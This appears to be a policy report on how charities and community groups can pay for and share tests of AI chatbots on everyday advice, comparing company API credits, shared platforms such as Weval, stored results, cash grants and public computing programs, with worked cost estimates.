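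*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the outside evaluators as a few government agencies and a small number of specialized private organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research. These evaluators often focus on particular risks, so even if developers paid for many more such evaluations, tenants might still learn nothing about the quality of eviction advice.

### Should a company pay for a test of its own product?

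*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford policy paper, lists conflicts of interest as a central problem when companies assess their own models. Free credits create a weaker version of the same conflict. The charity writes the questions and grades the answers, but the company decides which charities get credits.

By choosing who receives credits, a company can skew the evidence even if it never interferes with a result. Suppose ten groups apply, and the company supports the five whose topics it finds most interesting. All five may report honestly, but the public will hear less about the other topics. OpenAI judges whether proposals fit its research priorities, and Anthropic chooses the recipients of its science credits at its sole discretion. A charity that hopes for a second award also has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

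The terms can create other ties. The rules of Anthropic's science program let the company use recipients' names and photographs in advertising, worldwide and permanently, without paying them. Recipients must also take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic can cancel the program at any time. A housing charity that is about to publish a report on a company's mistakes might not want to appear in that company's publicity.

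However, $1,000 is a small sum, and a charity that pays for its own API use still depends on the company for access. If the charity can publish whatever it finds, the credits give the company little control over the result. Refusing the credits could mean nobody runs the test, especially for agents.

Companies can state in writing that researchers are free to publish. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of how people use Claude, each drawing on about 250,000 conversations. The teams saw only summaries of the conversations. Their agreements limited Anthropic's review to privacy, accuracy, confidential information and information that could help people misuse Claude, and stated that the researchers could publish inconvenient findings.

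This is encouraging, but a right to review accuracy could let a company dispute findings that embarrass it. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run, so it is unlikely to negotiate a similar agreement with every charity that wants $1,000. The official rules for its science credits neither protect nor restrict the publication of findings. OpenAI tells applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before they apply, and it makes sense for a charity to do so before writing a proposal.

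Credits this small probably do little damage to a charity's independence, but most question-and-answer tests are cheap enough to run without them. If the tenants' group plans to publish a failure rate for a named chatbot, it should pay the $64 itself, because accepting credits would give the company's critics and defenders an easy argument. If it only wants to choose a chatbot, it can reasonably accept the credits and disclose them. The benefits-advice group has more to gain from credits, so before accepting them it should get written permission to publish its results.

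Professional evaluators also rely on disclosure. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models and studies trends in AI, commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. A charity could disclose its free credits in one sentence that names the company, the amount and the date.

Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies, including Google, on how much they disclose. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. According to a footnote, the team had finalized all scores before then, he left the project, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. A small charity could face the same problem if the volunteer who sets up its evaluation harness works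 for one of the companies being tested.

### Account suspension and safe harbors

A company can also stop a test by suspending the tester's account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarizes a review of seven leading developers, none of which fully protected outside researchers. Their terms of service often prohibited safety testing, including jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). According to Stanford HAI, researchers had to wait for approval from unresponsive access programs or risk losing their accounts.

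The housing charity runs little risk of this, because its questions look like those any tenant would ask. A domestic violence charity runs more risk, because a victim who asks how to find a tracker on her phone may sound much like a stalker who wants to hide one. Anthropic doesn't exempt recipients of science credits from its usage policy, and it acts when an organization's rate of violations passes a threshold. An account used only for testing would send hundreds of such questions, so even a few mistaken flags per hundred could push it past that threshold. OpenAI also holds credit recipients to its ordinary policies, and tells anyone suspended by mistake to appeal through its help center.

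In 2024, a group of researchers proposed that companies adopt a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who test AI systems in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. One part of the proposal, a legal safe harbor, would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains that this wouldn't prevent a company from suspending or slowing down their accounts, so the researchers also proposed a technical safe harbor against those measures. The technical safe harbor is probably more useful to a small charity, because a suspension can happen automatically and a lawsuit over ordinary questions is unlikely.

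Some companies already offered legal protection, but mostly to people who find security flaws such as unauthorized account access. In a version of the proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the researchers treated Cohere and OpenAI as partial exceptions. They noted that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith.

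Since January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, has offered its customers a standard safe harbor for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action against it, make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them. It covers only systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne's summary doesn't mention account suspensions, though the exceptions to the terms of service might help.

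Adopting the safe harbor is voluntary, and the developers of the most popular chatbots have been cautious. When HackerOne announced it, the company named Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep tighter control over outside security research. OpenAI, for example, selects its own network of testers and assigns their work. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

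A charity whose test includes sensitive questions can limit the damage if the company suspends its account. It should describe the test to the company in advance, keep the reply, and start with a pilot of 20 questions to see whether any trigger a warning. The testing software should save each answer as it arrives. If the charity also runs its own chatbot through the same company, it should ask whether it can run the test from a separate account, because suspending a shared one could cut off the people who use the chatbot for help.

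## Shared tools, test sets and results

If ten tenants' groups in England want to test the same chatbots on the same law, they can do most of the work once and split the cost. Counting volunteers' time, this would cut the middle budget for the tenants' group from about $7,700 to $2,300 each. Groups can share software, questions or results, and each lowers a different part of the cost formula:

| What groups share | What it lowers | What each group still needs |
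|---|---|---|
| Software and hosting | Set-up costs in *D*, hosting in *U* | Questions, a rubric and reviewers |
| Questions and rubrics | Writing costs in *D*, revision in *U* | Answers, grading and a check that the questions fit |
| Stored answers and scores | *M* × *N* × *k* × *a*, plus grading if the group accepts the scores | Its own reviewers, and new runs for new models |

### How Weval works

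CIP runs Weval, which Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* calls "a free and open platform". A test on Weval goes through four steps:

1. A contributor writes a "blueprint", a file of prompts with a list of things each answer should do. It can also include ideal answers, sources and a weight for each criterion.
2. The contributor tries it in the Sandbox Studio, an online editor that sends the prompts to live models free of charge.
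3. The contributor keeps the results, shares them privately, or proposes the blueprint for the public library through GitHub, a website for sharing code.
4. Software regularly checks the library for new or outdated blueprints, runs them and publishes the results. Contributors can then see whether a model's scores have changed after an update.

The library accepts subjects such as discrimination, the rule of law and situations where bad answers could harm the public, so eviction advice would probably qualify. It already has similar tests on maternity benefits in Uttar Pradesh and on fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system.

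Two open-weight judge models, Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-120B, grade the answers unless the contributor chooses others. Weval normally has them score each criterion in quarter steps from 0 to 1 and combines their scores. Software can also check for particular words without a judge, but these checks need care. If the housing charity failed every answer containing "section 21", it would fail a correct answer explaining that landlords can no longer issue section 21 notices.

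Beginners can also make mistakes with the scoring rules. Weval lets contributors list alternative ways to satisfy a rubric, and according to its documentation, misplaced nesting in the file can sharply lower scores. In one of the documentation's examples, an answer averages 75% on the required criteria but only 10% on the best alternative, for a total of 42.5%. Averages can also hide dangerous mistakes. An answer that gets the eviction date wrong but meets three criteria for tone scores 75% with equal weights, and 50% even if the date counts three times as much as each other criterion, so the charity should look at the score for the date separately.

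Weval's free service would save the tenants' group up to $155 in model fees and some of the 16 hours it spends on set-up and typing. It would still need the lawyer, who costs $2,250, to check the draft answers and the judges' grades. The group should also find out whether the models have web search switched on. The benefits-advice group couldn't run its agents on Weval because the platform's experimental tool feature records which tools a model tries to use but doesn't run them.

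Groups that install Weval's software on their own computer can also test chat apps. Weval combines the prompts into one text, and a volunteer pastes it into the app and then pastes the reply back into Weval. This is much faster than typing 50 questions, but a chatbot that receives 50 questions at once may answer each more briefly than it would for a tenant asking only one.

### Weval's size and funding

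Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations* describes 28 evaluations and gives the number of blueprints in each of ten categories. The largest category has 26. A blueprint can belong to several categories, so these numbers can't be added to get the size of the library.

The platform was still active in October 2026. The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) *AI Models Know What Women, Peace and Security Is* (2026) reports that CIP had developed the platform further over the previous few months. The nonprofit Our Secure Future had used it to test whether models consider women's needs and roles in armed conflict.

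The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) lets contributors run tests for free, so it has to cover the fees for using the models from its own funds or donated access. CIP's *Democracy and AI* lists six funders for 2025, including Omidyar Network, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, but not the amounts they gave. CIP also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, whose models it may test, among its partners. Outsiders can inspect the public blueprints and the code, which makes it harder for CIP to favor a partner unnoticed.

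Some partners have added a good deal of local work to the free software. SimPPL, for example, tested health advice in three Indian languages with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed. The platform's budget wouldn't show the value of those professionals' time.

### Free harnesses

A group that doesn't want to depend on Weval can use a free evaluation harness. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes one called Inspect. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, offers another called lighteval, along with a guidebook, through *OpenEvals*.

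The programmer Simon Willison has released a smaller tool called smevals. He suggests having an AI assistant write the test files. The tool collects answers and grades them in separate steps, so a second group could apply its own rubric to the same answers. It can also turn the results into a simple web page.

These tools save a group from writing its own software, but the worked budgets already assume that the software is free. The remaining cost is the time of someone who can install the software, get access to the models and notice when a run has failed.

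### Stored results

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that researchers keep paying for the same runs. An AI company pays for a large test, academics pay to repeat part of it, and then auditors and journalists pay again. Most publish only a final score, so the next team can't reuse the individual answers. The article also claims that using the results of expensive tests twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. This is probably too strong, because using results twice only halves the cost per use, while the article credits one method of shortening agent tests with savings of 2 to 3.5 times.

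Every Eval Ever is meant to make test results easier to reuse by providing a common file format and a public database. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a research group based at Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the nonprofit EleutherAI. Each file records who ran the test, which model they used, its settings and how to interpret the score. Contributors can add the individual questions and answers, and free converters translate results from Inspect and other harnesses.

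By June 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, according to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports about 230,000 results and estimates that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000, or about $1.60 each. That estimate excludes agents, reasoning models and repeat runs, which cost more. If each result paired one model with one benchmark, the database would contain less than half a percent of possible pairs.

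The housing charity could use these results to rule out weak models, but not to choose between close competitors. Scores for supposedly identical tests can differ by as much as 20 points, partly because harnesses grade answers differently. Developers disclosed settings such as temperature (which controls how much answers vary) less than a quarter of the time. But when the project's researchers reran some tests, most results matched the official ones. The database also leans toward American commercial models, which suits a charity whose clients use ChatGPT but not a group looking for a model that works in a small language.

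Community Evals, which Hugging Face launched in February 2026, shows test scores on the pages where people choose models. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send a score to a model's page with a link to the full record. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a "verified" badge means someone ran the test with Inspect on Hugging Face's own service. The badge confirms how the test was run, but a badly written test could still earn one. Most of the site's model pages are for open-weight models, so Community Evals is more useful to a group choosing a model for its own chatbot than to one testing ChatGPT.

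Reusing stored answers saves little money on ordinary questions but more on agent tests. If the health charity found all its answers in a database, it would save $126 of the $14,047 that its first round costs, not counting donated time. The benefits-advice group could save $2,700 by reusing another group's 1,200 agent runs, if both groups used the same form and agents. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) calls organizing agent tests for reuse the main challenge of the year.

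Past results could also make later agent tests shorter. Five groups that each ran two different agents on the same tasks would have ten runs after a single round, enough to start using Ndzomga's filter for choosing informative tasks. But stored results go out of date quickly, and a charity can't learn how a new model will answer from last year's results for an older one.

### Splitting the cost

If *m* groups split a shared cost *F* equally and each has a local cost *v*, then:

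Cost per group = F/m + v

For the tenants' groups, *F* is about $5,980. It covers the lawyer, the model fees and 99 volunteer hours spent on questions and set-up. Each group would still spend 47 hours agreeing on what matters, having tenants rate answers and writing up its results, so *v* is about $1,700.

The table also applies the formula to the other two middle budgets. The health charities each work in a different language but share the hosting, the technical work and a set of questions. This generously assumes that translation is free. The benefits-advice groups all use the same form and share everything except the transcript reading and the donated hours.

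| Groups | Tenants' groups, same law | Health charities, different languages | Benefits-advice groups, same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,680 | $16,870 | $13,740 |
| 2 | $4,690 | $14,820 | $8,860 |
| 5 | $2,900 | $13,590 | $5,940 |
| 10 | $2,300 | $13,180 | $4,960 |
| No limit | $1,700 | $12,770 | $3,990 |

These estimates cover each group's costs in cash and donated time. With ten groups sharing, the tenants' groups save 70% and the benefits-advice groups 64%, but the health charities save only 22%. Each health charity still has to pay native speakers and clinicians who can read its language, and its cost can't fall below $12,770 however many partners it has.

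The local cost exceeds a group's share of the common cost once *m* is greater than *F/v*. This happens with four tenants' groups or three benefits-advice groups, so a small partnership gets most of the benefit of sharing. For the health charities, the local cost is larger even when a charity works alone.

Sharing questions across languages can cost more than writing new ones. The health charity's budget assumes that translation costs 10 cents a word, so a 75-word question costs $7.50 to translate. If a native speaker earning $15 an hour takes 20 minutes to write a new one, it costs $5. At these rates, professional translation is cheaper only for questions under 50 words. Machine translation costs less, but someone still has to check it.

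The formula leaves out the time groups spend working together. A two-hour meeting with one person from each of ten groups takes 20 person-hours, worth about $720. The formula also assumes that every group pays, but groups may be tempted not to when the results are public. If the lawyer makes a mistake in a shared reference answer, all ten groups will repeat it, so a second lawyer should check a sample of the answers.

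Each tenants' group's cash cost falls from $2,405 to about $240, and its volunteer time falls from 146 hours to 57. A group that couldn't spare a volunteer for a month might be able to spare one for a week and a half.

### Keeping questions out of training data

Public questions are easy to share, but they can end up in training data and inflate later scores. Weval's public blueprints are especially exposed because they include the grading criteria and sometimes the ideal answers, and CIP lets anyone reuse them without restriction. Some of the questions were public before the blueprints were, including those from a dataset of farmers' questions collected by the nonprofit Digital Green.

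If a model learns the correct eviction rule from a published test answer, tenants who ask about that rule benefit. But the model's score will overstate how well it handles everything else.

The usual remedy is a holdout set, which is questions that testers keep private. Many professional tests lack one. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a study of 17 agent benchmarks, of which seven had no holdout set and another five held out the wrong kind of task.

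The tenants' groups could publish 150 of their 250 questions and keep a random 100 private. If a chatbot then passed 90% of the public questions and 80% of the private ones, the gap would be 10 points, with a margin of error of about 9. That gap would suggest that the chatbot had been trained on the public questions, but a smaller one could easily be due to chance.

Private test questions are harder to share, because every group with a copy could leak them by accident. One trusted group or a university could hold the questions and run the test for everyone. It should use a paid API whose terms rule out training on customers' data, because each run sends the questions to the company whose model is being tested.

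Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a test. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact is building a benchmark that it promises will be public and auditable. Testers could compromise by publishing questions when they retire them. The worked budgets assume that testers replace a fifth of the questions in each later round, so outsiders could inspect that fifth while the rest stayed private.

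### Local rubrics

A group that borrows a rubric also adopts its authors' idea of a good answer. In Our Secure Future's test, models had to brief a commander using a short military report that mentioned 8,000 displaced people. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol gave professional-sounding assessments but never mentioned women or girls. The nonprofit counted the omission as a failure, partly because women and children usually make up most of the displaced people in that area. A rubric that covered only military analysis might have passed the same answers.

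Organizations can share a platform and still use their own rubrics. Our Secure Future wrote its own scenarios and criteria for an earlier test on Weval. Models rarely recommended consulting affected communities before acting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Women Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*. Another organization had already reported the same weakness, and the finding is more convincing because it didn't depend on one set of questions or one rubric.

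A test with local questions may still not grade answers by local standards. For a Weval test about Sri Lanka, the local organization Factum supplied the prompts, but Google's Gemini Deep Research compiled the rubrics from a collection of research. Local reviewers should at least edit such rubrics before anyone uses them to rank models.

Even a carefully negotiated rubric can leave some people out. CIP asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what makes an AI system politically biased. The process produced 107 criteria, and CIP reports more than 70% consensus across political groups. That is a lot of agreement on such a divided subject, but a rubric based on it would still conflict with the views of a sizable minority.

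Weval's alternative criteria can accommodate some disagreement. One tenants' group might want a direct answer, while another wants the chatbot to ask first who the landlord is. A shared rubric could accept either. But Weval counts only the better-scoring alternative, so the total wouldn't show which group's standard an answer had met. If the difference matters, the groups should share the answers and grade them separately. Grading 600 answers this way would cost each group about $340, nearly all of it to pay people to check the judge model.

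Drupal, a community of developers who maintain free website software, plans to store its test cases separately from its rubrics and judge prompts. A tenants' group that did the same could replace a rubric without rewriting its test cases.

### Who controls the platform

CIP decides which topics Weval's public library accepts, which models grade by default, and how to combine scores into leaderboards. The "global fluency" leaderboard, for example, merges tests of regional knowledge, smaller languages and cultural competence, so a model could rank highly and still serve one language badly. Community groups that supply many of the questions could reasonably ask for a say in these decisions, for example through seats on a committee that reviews new blueprints and leaderboard changes.

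Contributors to Every Eval Ever can't delete or secretly overwrite a record, and conflicting results stay in the database side by side. A company that disliked a charity's result could submit its own but couldn't remove the charity's.

A platform needs money and staff to keep running, whatever its rules. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team stopped testing new models to work on reliability, so anyone who relied on it for current scores had to look elsewhere. If CIP lost its funders, Weval's free runs and automatic retests could end too.

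Groups that use Weval wouldn't have to start again, because its license lets anyone run the code and the public blueprints are free to copy. They would need their own API accounts, someone to maintain the software, and their own copies of any private questions, rubrics and past answers.

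## Grants and public computing, and how the forms of support compare

A cash grant can pay for everything in the three worked budgets, but many funders make grants much larger than these budgets. In one American call for community AI projects in autumn 2026, the smallest grant was $75,000, about 31 times what the tenants' group needs. Public computing programs accept smaller requests, but their support would cover at most 6% of the tenants' group's cash costs and about 1% of the health charity's.

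### Grants to nonprofits that build AI tools

The AI for Global Development Accelerator supported eight nonprofits in Africa and Asia for a year from January 2025. OpenAI ran it with the Center for Global Development and the Agency Fund, a grantmaker that also lends its engineers to the organizations it supports. According to the Agency Fund's *AI for Global Development*, each nonprofit received $500,000 in cash, up to $100,000 in OpenAI credits, and advice from engineers, data scientists and behavioral scientists. The cash grants totaled $4 million.

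Some of the nonprofits' tests gave unwelcome results. The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator* reports that when Reach Digital Health in South Africa used AI to personalize survey questions for mothers, fewer mothers responded than to a fixed questionnaire sent by text message. But with the conversational version, mothers sent up to 42% more messages. Measuring only one of these effects would have given a misleading picture of the tool.

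Even with this much money, nonprofits working in languages such as Swahili and Hausa often relied on small samples of human ratings or on private test sets, so other groups couldn't easily repeat their work. They also had little incentive to share the speech and text they had collected at great expense. A funder that wants other communities to benefit could require grantees to share their questions and ratings, and could pay them for the time this takes.

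Small communities would struggle to get into the Agency Fund's program. In its *Spring 2026 Open Call*, the fund asked for at least 1,000 users and a credible path to more than a million by 2030. A charity serving a language with 50,000 speakers can't meet the second condition.

Any group can use the evaluation playbook that grew out of the accelerator, however. Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets out a minimum test for anyone building an AI tool:

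- Write two or three rubrics, including at least one measure of safety.
- Decide what score the tool must reach before launch.
- Collect 30 to 50 examples of varied, important conversations with users.
- Have experts review the tool's answers as the builders change it.

This is about the size of the cheapest test the tenants' group could run, and it too is better for finding faults than for publishing a failure rate. Under the playbook, AI engineers are expected to lead the work, but consultants can fill the roles and one person can hold several.

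### Philanthropic funds open to community groups

Grant terms varied widely across four calls for proposals in 2026. The terms below come from Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation, and two listings on the grants website fundsforNGOs, *RFPs* (2026) and *Call for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Funder | Total | Size of one grant | Who could apply | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
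| Humanity AI | $10 million | $75,000 to $1 million | US charities, or people sponsored by one | October 21 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million | About $307,000 on average | US charities with budgets of $500,000 to $10 million | July 15 |
| Coefficient Giving | $10 million to $30 million | Under $100,000 to $10 million | Applicants worldwide | August 21 |
| Arab Council for the Social Sciences | $24,000 | Up to $4,000 | Researchers studying AI in the Arab region | July 14 |

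Humanity AI comes closest to paying for community tests specifically. Its examples of eligible work include "Evaluations that center overlooked communities". Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, founded it as a five-year, $500 million initiative (Humanity AI, 2026). Grants can last up to three years, and Humanity AI pays them upfront where it can.

None of the three organizations in the worked budgets is an obvious fit for Humanity AI's call, which covers education, work and the economy, and the arts and humanities. The health charity and the tenants' group would struggle to qualify, though the benefits-advice group could argue that its work concerns the economy. Humanity AI also gives priority to open-weight and open-source models, which might put a test of ChatGPT at a disadvantage even if it is what clients use. The call excludes projects that are only research, so a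 group would need a plan for acting on its results.

The OpenAI Foundation gave priority to legal aid and public benefits, which suits the benefits-advice group. One of its 163 grantees, JustFix in New York, is working with renters and legal aid organizations on AI tools that help people deal with eviction, according to *Supporting Communities* (2026). Most grantees can spend the money as they like, so JustFix could use some of it to pay lawyers to check the tools' answers, but the foundation's published terms don't require testing.

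The minimum budget of $500,000 excludes most American nonprofits. The foundation also accepted some community foundations that pass money on to smaller groups, which is probably the only way a tenants' group could benefit. Grantees can choose any company's products, but a group that used this money to test OpenAI's models should disclose the grant, as it would disclose free credits.

Many small nonprofits already spend more than they receive, so they can't afford to run a test before they have funding for it. Competition for grants is also strong. The OpenAI Foundation called the response to its first fund, in 2025, "overwhelming".

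### Public computing programs

In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers free use of computers, data and AI models. It has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making NAIRR permanent. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026).

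American community groups can apply, at least under the pilot's rules. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists nonprofits among the eligible institutions, and AI safety and individual health among the subjects of interest. Applicants need an email address from their institution, so a volunteer with only a Gmail account could not apply. A full application requires a three-page proposal, and approved projects last 12 months.

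A smaller "start-up" request would suit a charity better. It needs only a short description, and NAIRR Pilot (2025) promises an award within two weeks. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) gives three months as the maximum length of these projects and lists API credits for OpenAI and Anthropic among NAIRR's resources. An American charity may therefore be able to test those companies' models without applying to either of them.

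But NAIRR doesn't pay reviewers. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the pilot provides no money for the research itself and expects applicants to have other funding. The permanent program could change this rule, along with the others.

The British equivalent, the AI Research Resource, offers time on supercomputers. Its entry-level option, the Gateway route, gives a project up to 10,000 hours on graphics processors to use within three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, so the full allocation would be worth about $25,000. The health charity needs 20 hours, worth $50, and can't use the rest to test closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

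UKRI, the public body that funds British research, opens the Gateway route to researchers from universities, industry and "other organisations". The grants website showmethemoney interprets this as including charities, but adds that the lead applicant must have a contract that outlasts the project. A tenants' group with no employees might have nobody eligible to apply. UKRI (2025) also limits fundamental research to research organizations, so a charity would have to present its test as something else, such as a feasibility study.

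Another option, Rapid Access, gives small and medium-sized organizations up to 20,000 hours, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. But *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* says it supports the early development of AI products before they go on sale. It might help a charity building its own chatbot, but not one testing somebody else's.

Free processors are most useful for very large jobs on open-weight models, such as Samiksha's 1.3 million judge calls. Few small groups have a job of that size.

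### Proposals for paying outside testers

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the largest AI companies pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in equipment and facilities for general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at mid-2025 levels. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society.

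The fund would choose and pay the testers, so no company could reward a lenient tester with more work. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, whose auditor overlooked its fraud while earning millions from it in consulting fees. They would also rotate testers who work with a single company, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalize companies that retaliate.

These rules weaken the influence of any one company, but not that of the industry as a whole. If the fund's testers embarrassed all its contributors, the companies could cut their payments together. A company could also refuse to join and keep its money. A government could solve both problems by making the payment a compulsory levy, though it would then have to define which investments count.

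The fund is meant for severe risks. Testers would need strong internal security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems, and a tenants' group has neither. The fund could still reserve some money for tests of everyday harm under simpler rules. One percent of a $10 million contribution is $100,000, enough for seven tests like the health charity's or 41 like the tenants' group's.

The Oxford memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (January 2025) considers who should write each test: government institutes, institutes working with hired experts, outside groups with grants, or the AI companies themselves. It recommends that governments first identify who has the skills, money, secret information and access to the model that the test requires, then choose among them according to their speed and independence.

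The memo's examples concern biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the same method works for eviction advice. A good test of that advice requires knowledge of local housing law, but no secret information or special access to a model. A government following the memo would therefore have good reason to give a grant to a housing charity. The memo warns that grants give public bodies less control over quality, so the government might also pay a second lawyer to check a sample of the charity's work.

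The memo suggests that governments increase the number of outside testers by offering quick grants and computing, clarifying testers' legal liability or temporarily taking it on, and negotiating access to models for them. Negotiated access could help the domestic violence charity whose test questions might get its account suspended. The memo also suggests officially accrediting testers, which could hurt small groups if companies then ignored everyone without accreditation. A government could reduce this risk by accrediting a shared host, such as a university, that checks several groups' tests.

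The memo predicts that subsidies will be most useful in the first two to four years, until a market for evaluations develops. A market may develop for tests that companies or governments want to buy. It is much less likely for a test that serves 500 people, because the cost per person will still be high in four years. Small communities would probably need permanent support.

### Paying for people or for computing

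A funder that gave $10,000 in API credits could cover the model fees for 64 tests like the tenants' group's. But each group would still need $2,250 for a lawyer, and any that couldn't find it would have no credible test. The same $10,000 in cash could pay for four complete tests.

Credits are easier for an AI company to give, because supplying its own models may cost it less than the list price, and recipients can't spend the credits on something else. Credits make the most sense for groups that already have reviewers, or for tests of agents.

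Some funders now provide staff. The Agency Fund's 2026 accelerator places engineers, behavioral scientists and product managers in grantees' teams. Anthropic has announced Claude Corps, a $150 million program with 1,000 fellows, according to AI for Non Profits Network's *Weekly Briefing 06/16* (2026). That is $150,000 per fellow, enough for 62 tests like the tenants' group's.

Most small groups wouldn't need a full-time engineer for one test. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* recommends that funders build up a supply of consultants and other service providers. It mentions Project Tech4Dev and IDinsight, which already let organizations share technical staff. A few days of a shared engineer's time could save the benefits-advice group the $3,600 it would spend on a safe copy of the government website. But engineers can't replace the lawyer in the tenants' budget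 or the native speakers in the health charity's.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

Small grants are expensive to run relative to their size. Suppose a funder has $100,000 and spends $1,500 choosing and monitoring each recipient. It could pay for 25 tests like the tenants' group's, but $37,500 of the money would go to its own costs. The same $1,500 would add only 2% to a $75,000 grant, which may be one reason funders set high minimum grant sizes.

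Large tests give more precise results, but groups don't always need the precision. At an 80% pass rate, twenty-five tests of 250 questions would each have a margin of error of about 5 points. Combining all 6,250 questions into one test would reduce the margin to 1 point, but the added precision would rarely change anyone's choice of chatbot.

It matters more whether the groups need the same answers. If all 25 tenants' groups live under the same law, the funder can pay for one test and let them share it. If each group lives under different laws, the funder should pay for 25 small tests, even though the administration costs more. It can reduce that cost by using one short application form and having a community foundation distribute the grants.

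### The four forms of support compared

The shares in the table are estimates. They count only cash and apply to the first round of the middle budgets.

| | Company credits | Sharing among ten groups | Cash grants | Public computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: tenants' group | 3% to 6% | 90% | Up to 100% | 0% to 6% |
| Case B: health charity | 0.2% to 1% | 17% | Up to 100% | 0.4% to 1% |
| Case C: benefits-advice group | 9% to 24% | 77% | Up to 100% | 0% to 24% |
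| Who picks the questions | The group, on subjects the company accepts | The groups together | The group, on subjects the funder accepts | The group, on subjects the program accepts |
| Waiting time | 1 to 5½ months at OpenAI | As long as it takes to find partners | 11 weeks after the deadline at the OpenAI Foundation | 2 weeks to 2½ months at NAIRR |
| Independence from AI companies | Weak, because the company picks recipients | Depends on who funds the host | Strong, unless the funder has ties to a developer | Fairly strong, though companies supply some resources |
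| How long it lasts | 12 months at OpenAI | While the groups and host keep going | Up to 3 years at Humanity AI | 3 to 12 months per project |

The lower figures for company credits apply if one company gives them, and the higher ones apply if every company does. The lower figures for public computing are for British processor time, and the higher ones apply if NAIRR supplies credits for every model in the test. The figures in the sharing column apply if ten groups split the common costs equally.

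The tenants' group should share a test with other groups and look for one small grant or a law clinic that will work for free. A $4,000 grant, the size the Arab Council offers, would pay for the shared test and one later round of testing. Company credits and NAIRR would save too little to justify much paperwork.

**The health charity** needs cash, because its largest expense is paying native speakers. Six charities working in six languages would together need about $84,000, which would meet Humanity AI's minimum, but that call didn't cover health. Coefficient Giving's call did, and it had no such minimum, so it would have been a better place to apply. Sharing hosting and technical help would save the charities comparatively little.

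The benefits-advice group could combine three kinds of help. API credits for all the models and an engineer to build the website would cover 56% of its cash budget, leaving $5,031 for advisers to write tasks and read transcripts. If three groups shared the tasks, each would need about $2,800. An American group should try NAIRR first, because it could have an answer in two weeks and its credits wouldn't come from the companies it is testing.

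This ranking depends heavily on the chance of winning a grant. If an application takes 20 hours of volunteer time, worth $723, the tenants' group needs at least a 30% chance of getting its $2,405 to justify the effort. The health charity needs only about a 5% chance, and the benefits-advice group about 6%. A long application makes sense for the two larger tests even if most applicants fail, but applying makes sense for the tenants' group only if the funder has a short form or few competitors.

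The ranking would also change if some of the labor were free. If a law clinic did the lawyer's work, one company's credits would cover 41% of what the tenants' group still had to pay. For the benefits-advice group, the share that credits would cover depends largely on which agents it tests. In its low budget, where each run costs 20 cents, credits for every model would cover only 9% of the cash costs.

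The best option may not be available when a group needs it. All four calls for proposals had closed by the end of October 2026, so a group that started looking in December would have to wait for new ones. In the meantime, it could run the 30-question test and show a funder any serious mistakes it found as evidence that a larger test is needed.
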